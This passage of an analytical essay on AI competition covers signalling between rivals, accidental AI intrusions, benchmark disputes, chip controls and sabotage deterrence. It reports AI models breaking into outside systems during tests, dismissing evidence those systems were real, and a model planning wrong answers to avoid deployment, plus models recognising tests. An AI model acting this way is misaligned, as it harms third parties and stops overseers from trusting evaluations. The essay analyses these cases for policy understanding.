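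Google handled its accident differently. Irregular, the firm that had run the tests, told Google about the intrusions in late July, but Rediff reports that Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked about them in September. Google did inform the three victims and the federal authorities. It argued that a public announcement was unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it detected the mistake. That may be right, but a company with something to hide would also have kept quiet, so other companies could have learned nothing from Google's silence.

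A victim might also be somewhat reassured if an intruder stopped. In a deliberate probe, stopping would suggest that the prober had set a limit and could keep to it. Anthropic found that this inference can fail when a model is responsible. One of its research models called off an attack after realising the target was real. When researchers reran the model from points in the same episode, it usually carried on, so the company concluded that the stop may have been luck. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. This was close to a real case of Levine and Ohanian's committed challenger, which sometimes can't stop.

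Even an owner with complete records can misread what happened. In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, which had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company needed several kinds of experiment to reach that view, including some that examined the models' internal workings. A victim with only its own server logs would have much less evidence.

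Accidents of this kind also make deliberate acts easier to deny. If accidental and deliberate intrusions were equally common, a victim with no other evidence should think there was a 50% chance that a given intrusion was deliberate. If accidents became nine times as common as deliberate intrusions, that chance would fall to 10%. The victim would then have good reason to hold back until it knew more, so a rival that had broken in on purpose would learn even less from the victim's restraint.

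The risks could be greater between governments. Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) reports that former officials and security experts think ageing systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could open similar paths into government networks. A government could also be the party responsible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during testing, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. A foreign organisation that traced such actions to the institute might reasonably have suspected that the British state had ordered them.

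Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* describes how blaming the wrong party for an attack could lead to war. In its scenario, a group with no government ties uses an AI agent to shut down part of the American power grid. Some influential Americans blame China on circumstantial evidence, the president orders an attack on Chinese power grids, and China retaliates. The scenario depends on several people making bad decisions in a row, so it does not show that such a war is likely.

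But it starts with a serious attack from an unknown source, and Hugging Face was in that situation for several days. An incident-reporting channel between Washington and Beijing would help only if each government could quickly find out what its own country's models had done.

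## Hidden capabilities and what a response cannot show

A company that is slow to discover what its models have done may not know everything they can do either, and its rivals know even less. This limits what a prober can learn from a rival's silence. The prober can't tell from outside whether the rival is unable to respond, unwilling to, unaware that anything happened, or waiting for a better moment.

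### Unable, unwilling, unaware or waiting

Suppose A launches a minor feature early to see whether B will launch something comparable. B will do so only if it is both capable, meaning that it has a strong model ready, and resolved, meaning that it accepts the risk of releasing that model in a hurry. B's capability and resolve can each be high or low, and A thinks the four combinations are equally likely.

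If B does nothing, A can rule out that B is both capable and resolved. B is capable in only one of the three remaining cases, so the chance that B is capable falls from 50% to 33%. The chance that B is resolved falls by the same amount, so A can't tell whether B lacks capability, resolve or both.

Now suppose that B notices only 60% of such launches. It responds with probability 0.15 (0.25 × 0.6) and stays silent with probability 0.85. A capable B accounts for 0.35 of that silence, 0.25 because it lacks resolve and 0.10 because it missed the launch. So after a silence:

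chance that B is capable = 0.35 ÷ 0.85 = 0.41

If a capable and resolved B would also hold back half the time after noticing, perhaps to save its model for a larger launch, the figure is 46%, and A has learned almost nothing.

A could repeat the probe. If B has a fresh 60% chance of noticing each time and never waits, a second silence lowers the chance that B is capable to 37%, and a third lowers it to 35%. More silences can't bring it below 33%, because repetition only reduces the chance that B hasn't noticed. To tell whether B is unable or unwilling to respond, A needs a different kind of evidence. For example, if A found out independently that B had a strong model, a single silence would cut the chance that B was resolved from 50% to 29%.

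A needs to know why its rival didn't respond, because that reason may no longer hold when A takes the larger step. A company that wouldn't rush out a model to match a minor feature might do so to match a flagship launch, and one that had nothing ready in April may have something by September.

### Why missiles are easier to count

Military planners face the same problem, but they can sometimes measure a rival's capability by counting its weapons. In the late 1950s, American officials greatly overestimated the number of Soviet long-range missiles, and satellite photographs revealed the error within a few years. Satellite photographs can also show how many data centres a developer has, but the developer can run its best, unreleased model on the same computers as its public ones.

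Developers also differ in how soon they release their best models. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while there is evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. If so, released models show most of what Chinese companies can do but lag behind what American companies have in-house. A Chinese company that probed an American one might then meet a stronger rival than the published scores suggest.

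Staged release can leave rivals unsure what a model can do. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, so for two months most rivals had to rely on what Anthropic and its partners said. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Rivals could then test a public model, but its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model and so still hid part of what Claude Fable 5 could do.

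Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish how much better the model was at finding them in practice. A rival would also have wanted to know why the model was ahead of the trend. If Anthropic had simply paid for an unusually large training run, its next model might bring a smaller gain, but if it had found a better method, the next gain could be just as large.

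The same doubt applies to China's silence that spring. If no Chinese company released a comparable model, either none had one or someone was withholding one. Their habit of releasing models early makes the first explanation more likely, but they would have an obvious reason to withhold a model that alarmed them.

### Two months behind, or eight

Outsiders can test a published model and still disagree about how good it is. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, put it eight months behind.

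CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It assigns each model a level of capability and each task a level of difficulty, choosing the levels that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The chance that a model solves a task is then:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

CAISI reports capability on a scale where an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus had about three times the odds. These are some of the results behind the scores:

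| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench | Programming | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |

CAISI describes the last two as held out, meaning that developers should not have been able to train on the questions. DeepSeek may have done worse on them because it had trained its model on material resembling the public tests, or because they require skills the model lacks. It's impossible to tell which from the scores alone. CAISI is an agency of a rival government, but it had committed to its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report.

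Estimates diverged again in July, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Six days after the release, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. One Washington analyst told Chow, "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on."

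The next day the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found the model well behind the leading American models at attacking computers. On 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

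Both sets of results can be right, since a model may be good at building websites and poor at breaking into networks. A model that is "well behind" can also still do harm. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and a government worried about attacks would care more about that success than about the average. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, so they based its overall cyber score on the Chrome tasks alone.

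Estimates also depend on how long the test tasks are. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British institute found leading models with published weights to be four to seven months behind closed ones on narrow cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was wider on longer simulated attacks.

In October the Chinese state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed gave index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a difference of 28%. Some of the change came from new models, but a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by three percentage points on OTIS-AIME-2025, where GPT-5.5 answered everything correctly, and by 34 points on PortBench.

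A planner judging whether China could answer an American launch therefore has to ask which ability the answer would require. In July, Kimi K3 was already a strong answer for a cheap website-building tool, but a much weaker one for a cyber operation.

Even an accurate score may not predict how useful a model is at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to compare forecasts with actual use. The length of real tasks that AI could finish inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark trends predicted. Naam could say little about Anthropic, which had not released equally detailed data.

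### What the owners don't know

These tests assume that a model does its best. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that this may stop being true once models can recognise a test. They imagine a coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning it would slip security flaws into its code. If a misaligned assistant did this on 1% of tasks, whatever the circumstances, then 1,000 tests without a flaw would reduce the chance that the assistant was misaligned to below 1 in 20,000.

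But if a misaligned assistant could always tell tests from real work, it would write clean code in all 1,000 tests, as an aligned one would. The likelihood ratio would be 1, and the chance that the assistant is misaligned would stay at 50%. This is a pooling equilibrium like those in earlier sections, except that the model is hiding its type, possibly from its own owner.

A model could hide an ability in the same way. Kovařík and colleagues describe a test in which Claude 3.7 read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then suspected that its ethics were being tested and answered correctly. In a November 2026 note covering 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, METR found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looks fake. That doesn't show that any of the models underperformed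 on purpose, but it makes this harder to rule out.

People can also rig a test. Kovařík and colleagues note that Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an emissions test, and that some smartphones run faster during common benchmarks. An AI developer could make its model look stronger to impress customers or weaker to calm a rival.

Owners also discover abilities that nobody hid. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of the company's pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls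 For Common AI Safety Limits*. Powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared once the loss fell below 0.8.

Pachocki stressed that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at each level. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when, after an upgrade, a model at about 0.76 began to solve important ones. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A rival that asked OpenAI what its next model could do might therefore get an honest but wrong answer.

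Rivals could still learn something about OpenAI's speed from the record. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 would take a developer 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

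Which rate will hold depends on why the loss fell faster. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all the delayed improvements in quick succession. If so, a rival that expected the new rate to continue would overestimate OpenAI. OpenAI attributes the speed-up mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and partly to AI automating the work. That fits a backlog fairly well, but if automation matters more than OpenAI thinks, a rival that expected a return to the old rate could be badly unprepared.

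Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training, which now use most of the computing power. Qian cites an estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026.

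Twelve days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Each curve shows roughly how fast one company's pretraining is improving. Zvi notes that models from different families can get different scores just because they divide text into different units or learned from different data, so it is hard to tell from the two curves which company is ahead.

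### Chips, evaluators and inspections

Computing power offers a rough check on test scores. ChinaTalk describes an estimate by the research group IFP that starts from America's 16-fold advantage in computing power. Based on past growth in capabilities with computing power, that advantage alone should put American models about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about half of this lead by distillation, which leaves a gap of about six and a half months. Test scores suggest a gap of about seven months. The agreement is encouraging, but IFP had little evidence on how much distillation helps, and ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese companies gain more from following American ones than IFP assumed.

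This kind of estimate is most useful against the fear that China has a secret model far ahead of its public ones, because such a model would probably need many advanced chips, which China lacks. Other counts, such as electricity generation, can mislead. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two thirds of it and that more power cannot make up for a lack of chips. Even a perfect chip count would not measure China's resolve.

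Outside evaluators can examine a model more closely if they have access to it. CAISI was able to run DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented American computers because DeepSeek had published the weights. The owner of an unreleased model has to give evaluators access first.

Anthropic did so between August and October 2026, when METR staff studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. They found that Anthropic's models had been improving on certain tasks about twice as fast as in previous years, and that the growing use of AI in research could explain about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). But Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung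 der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, says that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

A rival in particular may not want to rely on an outside evaluator's findings. Anthropic's competitors learned METR's conclusions but could not check them, and a Chinese official might not trust an American evaluator. Governments could try to verify each other's claims, but they have barely begun. In September the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A government could use the channel to ask whether the other side had noticed something, which would help if a rival was unaware, but it would not let either government examine the other's models.

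An inspector with enough access to find a secret model would also see methods worth copying and weaknesses worth attacking. A rival might therefore refuse inspection even if it had no secret model.

### Why Iraq kept inspectors out

Iraq repeatedly turned away weapons inspectors before the American invasion of 2003, although it was doing little to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein told the FBI after his capture that he had worried less about American punishment than about Iran discovering how weak Iraq was (cited in Schram 2020, *When Deterrence Fails*).

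Iraq's adversaries took its behaviour as a sign that it was developing such weapons, but Iraq had reason to refuse inspectors even without them. If an armed Iraq would have refused 90% of the time and an unarmed Iraq that feared Iran 80% of the time, a refusal should have raised an adversary's estimate that Iraq was armed from 50% to only 53%. An AI company with several audiences can create the same confusion. If it turns away an evaluator to hide a weak model from investors, a rival may conclude that it is hiding a strong one.

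Saddam misread the Americans too. In 1998 the United States had answered an earlier refusal with four days of bombing, and he said in captivity that he had thought Iraq could absorb another such attack. A prisoner's account of his own motives is weak evidence, but records of conversations before the war also show that he and his advisers expected air strikes rather than troops.

The hidden information in Schram's model is on the American side. A rising state chooses how far to build up its power. Its opponent can accept this, go to war at once, or use limited force, such as air strikes, to undo part of the build-up. Only the opponent knows how able and willing it is to use limited force. An opponent that is good at it will tolerate a larger build-up before going to war, because it can undo more of the build-up cheaply. Schram finds that the limit is:

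largest build-up tolerated = both sides' costs of war + F ÷ 4

F measures how good the opponent is at using limited force, and Schram measures the build-up by how much it would increase the rising state's chance of winning a war.

In one of Schram's examples, the rising state would lose the equivalent of 0.4 of the disputed prize by going to war, and its opponent would lose 0.1. The rising state thinks there is an 80% chance that its opponent is a ready striker, with F at 0.7, and a 20% chance that it is a reluctant one, with F at 0.5. The limits are 0.675 and 0.625 respectively. If the rising state goes to the higher limit, it does a little better against a ready striker but ends up at war with a reluctant one. Its expected payoff is 0.36 there and 0.395 at the lower limit, so it stops at the lower limit and there is no war.

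A ready striker benefits from this caution because it gets 0.45 of the prize, instead of the 0.40 it would get if the rising state knew its type and went to the higher limit. It therefore has good reason not to reveal how well it can use limited force.

Now suppose the opponent acquires better precision weapons and everyone knows it. F rises to 1.3 for a ready striker and 0.6 for a reluctant one, and the limits become 0.825 and 0.65. The higher limit is now worth 0.24 to the rising state and the lower one only 0.17, so the rising state accepts the 20% risk of war. The opponent is worse off than before if it is a ready striker and no better off if it is a reluctant one. Schram suggests something like this happened with Iraq. America's skill at air strikes may have persuaded Saddam that defiance would bring more bombing rather than an invasion, though nobody can know what he would have done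 otherwise.

An AI company might similarly want to hide that it can respond mildly. Suppose B could cheaply match any minor feature A launched. If A knew this, it could launch minor features without fearing a harsher response. B may do better if A believes that B's only response would be a price war, so B may leave a probe unanswered even though it is able and willing to respond.

Schram assumes that both sides can see the size of the build-up. That assumption fits Iraq, where the build-up in the model was the refusal of inspectors, which everyone could observe. It fits AI less well, because a developer's rivals may not know how capable its unreleased models are, and so may not know when the developer has passed the point where they had planned to respond.

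## Testing a rival's resistance: chip controls, accusations and sabotage

The United States has repeatedly put pressure on China's AI industry since 2025, and has sometimes eased it. China's responses have ranged from a press statement to export controls that threatened industries around the world. No public evidence shows that Washington meant any of these steps as a probe, but anyone considering a larger step could learn from China's responses.

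### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, made the H20, a weaker chip, for China after Washington limited its exports. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews, Washington banned the H20 too in April 2025, during a trade war, then lifted the ban in July and promised licences. Beijing then stopped China's biggest technology companies from buying chips designed for the Chinese market, such as Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, claiming that Chinese chips were now just as good, the article reports.

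In December 2025 President Trump offered China the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the terms set by a rule published in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought for use at home. The chips also had to pass through the United States for independent testing, and Washington would charge a 25% tariff on them.

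China's answer kept changing. In January it agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, and in March Tom's Hardware reported that Beijing had given full approval. By May Washington had cleared ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that the buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, and that Nvidia had not delivered any chips.

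The first chips arrived in August. Tencent and ByteDance received 10,000 each, a tenth of what Washington would allow them, and could use them only in Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border, according to BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*. By then Beijing was issuing import licences case by case, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Washington was issuing export licences the same way.

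In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. The company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

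Two days later a congressional committee released the licensing records. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December and May, and that Washington had approved 879,868. The licences suggested much stronger Chinese demand than deliveries did, since very few chips had reached the mainland.

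### Why China might refuse a chip it wants

The H200 offer had an ordinary commercial purpose. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for it for months, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. But China's answer still gives some evidence of how badly it needs American chips, which a prober would like to know.

Refusing Nvidia's H200 chips hurt Chinese companies. Alibaba and ByteDance were each reportedly ready to order more than 200,000. By Spence's reasoning, the refusal would be good evidence that China didn't depend on American chips if refusing would have hurt a dependent China much more. But Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, so refusing the H200 hurt them less than it seemed, and a dependent China might have refused it too.

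There are several other explanations. Dhar, in *议员披露：Nvidia 获准向与中国军方及 Megaspeed 关联公司出售芯片*, attributes the small number of approvals to Beijing's wish to promote Chinese technology and its suspicion of the detour through the United States. Engadget mentions a fear that chips sent this way have hidden vulnerabilities. It also mentions a Reuters report that unexplained changes on the American side had prompted the guidance to buyers.

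China may also have doubted that the offer would last, since Washington had banned the H20 and allowed it again within three months. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* suggests that the licensing records could help American policymakers who want a tougher crackdown. A buyer that built its business on H200s could lose its supply if Washington changed its policy again. If that was Beijing's worry, the refusal is better evidence about America's reliability than about the quality of Chinese chips.

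Washington could have tested these explanations by allowing a single shipment of chips directly from Taiwan, where Nvidia's supplier makes them. It would have given up one inspection and one tariff payment. If Beijing feared tampering, it should be more willing to accept chips sent this way, but the route would make little difference if it wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers.

The response also came from two parties with different aims. The companies wanted the chips, but their government held the companies back, so an observer who had asked only the companies would have predicted large imports.

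### A rule about subsidiaries

On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the affiliates rule, which extended export restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by parties on US restricted lists. Foreign organisations on these lists need a licence to receive certain American goods. Previously, a listed company's subsidiary escaped the restrictions if it was legally separate and not listed itself. The new rule adds listed parties' stakes together, so two listed companies with 30% and 20% would be enough, as National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains. The department's stated aim was to close a loophole, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*.

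In October China greatly widened its export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It also restricted lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds. The controls also applied outside China and included a rule on affiliates much like the American one, according to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and in November each government suspended its measures for a year.

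Jones Day points out that many of the listed organisations are in China, which could therefore expect the affiliates rule to affect it most. If Washington thought the rule was a small step, it was considering the rule's form rather than its reach. As with Lin-Greenberg's drones, whether a step counts as small depends on how the target sees it.

The rare-earth controls showed that China was able and willing to threaten a wide range of foreign industries. It is less clear whether Washington's affiliates rule caused them. China's own affiliates rule looks like a direct reply, and the two governments did trade one suspension for the other. But China had already restricted some rare earths in April, and it may have wanted leverage before the leaders met. If China was retaliating, Washington could maintain the supply of rare earths by avoiding similar rules, but if China wanted leverage, it would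 probably have imposed the controls at some point anyway.

Both governments have suspended their measures without repealing them, so each can still resume them. The suspensions now run until 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The text of the American rule remains in the regulations, and the department can bring it back without further notice.

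### The rule on rented chips

On 16 November 2026, a week after the extension, Washington added licensing rules for chip sales. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences.

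Like the affiliates rule, this one closed a way around existing controls. But China's first response, the next day, was only a warning. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

That doesn't show that China's resolve had weakened since 2025. Trump was due in the Chinese city of Shenzhen later that month and expected to meet Xi, so Beijing had reason to see what it could get by negotiating. The rule would also take time to have an impact. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that data centres already serving Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain licences. China could still let its suspension of the rare-earth controls lapse in January, so a stronger response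 then would not be surprising.

China's response may also depend on why it thinks Washington acted. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, blamed the rule on the controversy that had led Huang to resign from Nvidia the week before (the company later reinstated him). Chen Hong, a professor in Shanghai, attributed it to domestic political pressure and struggles between American departments, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. If Beijing agrees with them, it may learn little about Washington's long-term aims from the rule.

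The rule does make the H200 refusal easier to interpret. Once Chinese companies can no longer rent the chips abroad, China will give up more by refusing them at home, so a continued refusal will be better evidence that it can manage without them. For now, though, China has little to refuse, because Nvidia has stopped shipping.

### Accusations without penalties

Washington has also named Chinese companies in public without punishing them. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* notes that the agencies also recommended defences to American companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US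 Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), the agencies believed the Chinese companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of accusing Beijing of ordering the distillation.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. It called the accusation groundless, but also defended distillation as a common practice and pointed out that American companies had distilled Chinese models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry offered talks and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

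The denial carried almost no information, since Beijing would have denied the accusation whether or not it was true. Most of the September statement was also predictable from one the ministry made in July, when American officials were reportedly calling for an investigation of Chinese companies. The ministry said then that the claims had no basis in fact or law and called the threat of sanctions typical "AI hegemony", according to Cumhuriyet's *Çin'den ABD'ye yapay zeka şirketlerine yaptırım tehdidini durdurma çağrısı*.

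The ministry threatened countermeasures against penalties, not against further accusations, which suggests that Washington could go on naming companies at little risk. But China risked nothing by making this statement, and in November the ministry used much the same wording about the rule on rented chips, which was a real restriction rather than an accusation. The ministry's statements are therefore a poor guide to how far China would go. The rare-earth controls were a better guide, because China risked losing export sales and customers by imposing them.

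Beijing may have learned something about Washington from the advisory. American officials had threatened sanctions for months, but they imposed none when three security agencies finally set out the case in detail. China could conclude that Washington lacked resolve, that it wanted to protect the leaders' summit later that month, or that it was preparing the ground for penalties afterwards. The advisory would be closest to a probe if Washington was preparing for penalties, but the agencies also had the simpler purpose of helping American companies defend themselves.

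The six companies' later behaviour would be a better test of the accusation's effect. American developers can look for distillation attempts in their own traffic and compare the weeks before and after 8 September. But a fall in detected attempts could mean that the companies had stopped or that they had become better at hiding them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a far more dangerous form of pressure. They argue that states may come to deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War nuclear stand-off.

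The argument assumes that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, could dominate the others. It also assumes that the state's rivals know this, watch its progress, and would disable its project if they saw it getting close. A state that expects its project to be disabled has little reason to make the attempt. The threatened attacks would start with covert sabotage and could rise to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres.

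Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, but under MAIM it acts before its rival succeeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why the timing matters. In its nuclear example, striking first is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than:

smallest prize worth a first strike = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the strike. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 50%, victory must be worth more than 102. If π is 10%, victory must be worth more than 910, so an enemy that can reliably hit back is fairly safe. The paper argues that the loser of a race to highly capable AI would be unable to hit back. Any deterrent would therefore have to work before the race was over.

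Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. They expect states to be tempted by sabotage anyway and propose ways to make the situation more stable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) lists their proposals as better communication and verification, effective means of sabotage, data centres far from civilians, and mutual observation.

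A covert first attack would make a poor probe. Large training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, so the owner might mistake the sabotage for a fault, repair the damage and continue. The attacker would then have gained some time but deterred nobody and learned nothing about the target's resolve. To deter anyone, it would have to reveal the sabotage and give up deniability.

These milder options might also disappear. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) prefer deterrence to a race, but warn that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impractical, leaving a dangerously unstable situation in which states can threaten each other only with missiles. Making limited attacks more effective is also risky because it could encourage a rival to push further, as in Schram's model of Iraq.

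### Whether a rival could see the attempt coming

MAIM depends on states recognising a bid for dominance in time, and AI Frontiers gives four reasons to doubt they could. A better algorithm may matter as much as chips and data centres, as DeepSeek's R1 model showed when it surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough might come too fast for spies to report it. The work is also spread over many laboratories, and the spying itself could provoke a crisis.

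States could therefore miss a rival's bid for superintelligence or see one that isn't there. In AI Frontiers' example of a false alarm, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistakes this for such a bid. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could have misled an observer in the same way if the reason for them had not been public.

Suppose that a government sees a 5% chance that its rival is making a bid this year. Its spies would raise the alarm 90% of the time if there was a bid and 10% of the time if there wasn't. After an alarm:

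chance of a real bid = (0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32

Suppose the government would lose 10 if the bid succeeded, and sabotage would certainly stop it. Waiting then has an expected loss of 3.2. If retaliation for the sabotage would bring a loss of only 1, the government should attack, although about two thirds of such attacks would hit a harmless project. If retaliation would bring a loss of 5, perhaps because the rival has nuclear weapons, the government should hold back, even with the same intelligence. A rival that understood this could ignore the threat of sabotage and go ahead with its bid.

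False alarms also weaken deterrence because they punish states that comply, which breaks Schelling's rule for threats. Suppose that success would be worth 10 to the rival, that an attack would do 2 worth of damage to it, and that every alarm leads to an attack. With the spies above, the rival would lose 0.8 on average by making a bid and only 0.2 by complying, so it would comply. If the spies caught 80% of bids and raised false alarms 20% of the time, it would gain 0.4 on average by making a bid and lose 0.4 by complying, so it would make the bid.

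A further difficulty is that if the threat works, real bids become rare and nearly all alarms are false. Once the government put the chance of a bid at 1% instead of 5%, an alarm would raise it to only about 8%. The expected loss from waiting would then be smaller than the loss from even the milder retaliation, so the government would stop attacking and bids would become attractive again. The LessWrong post *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM never settles into an equilibrium. That may be too strong, since the two sides could settle into a pattern of occasional bids and occasional attacks, but such a pattern would be much less reassuring than the Cold War comparison suggests.

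### Red lines, nuclear weapons and the reply

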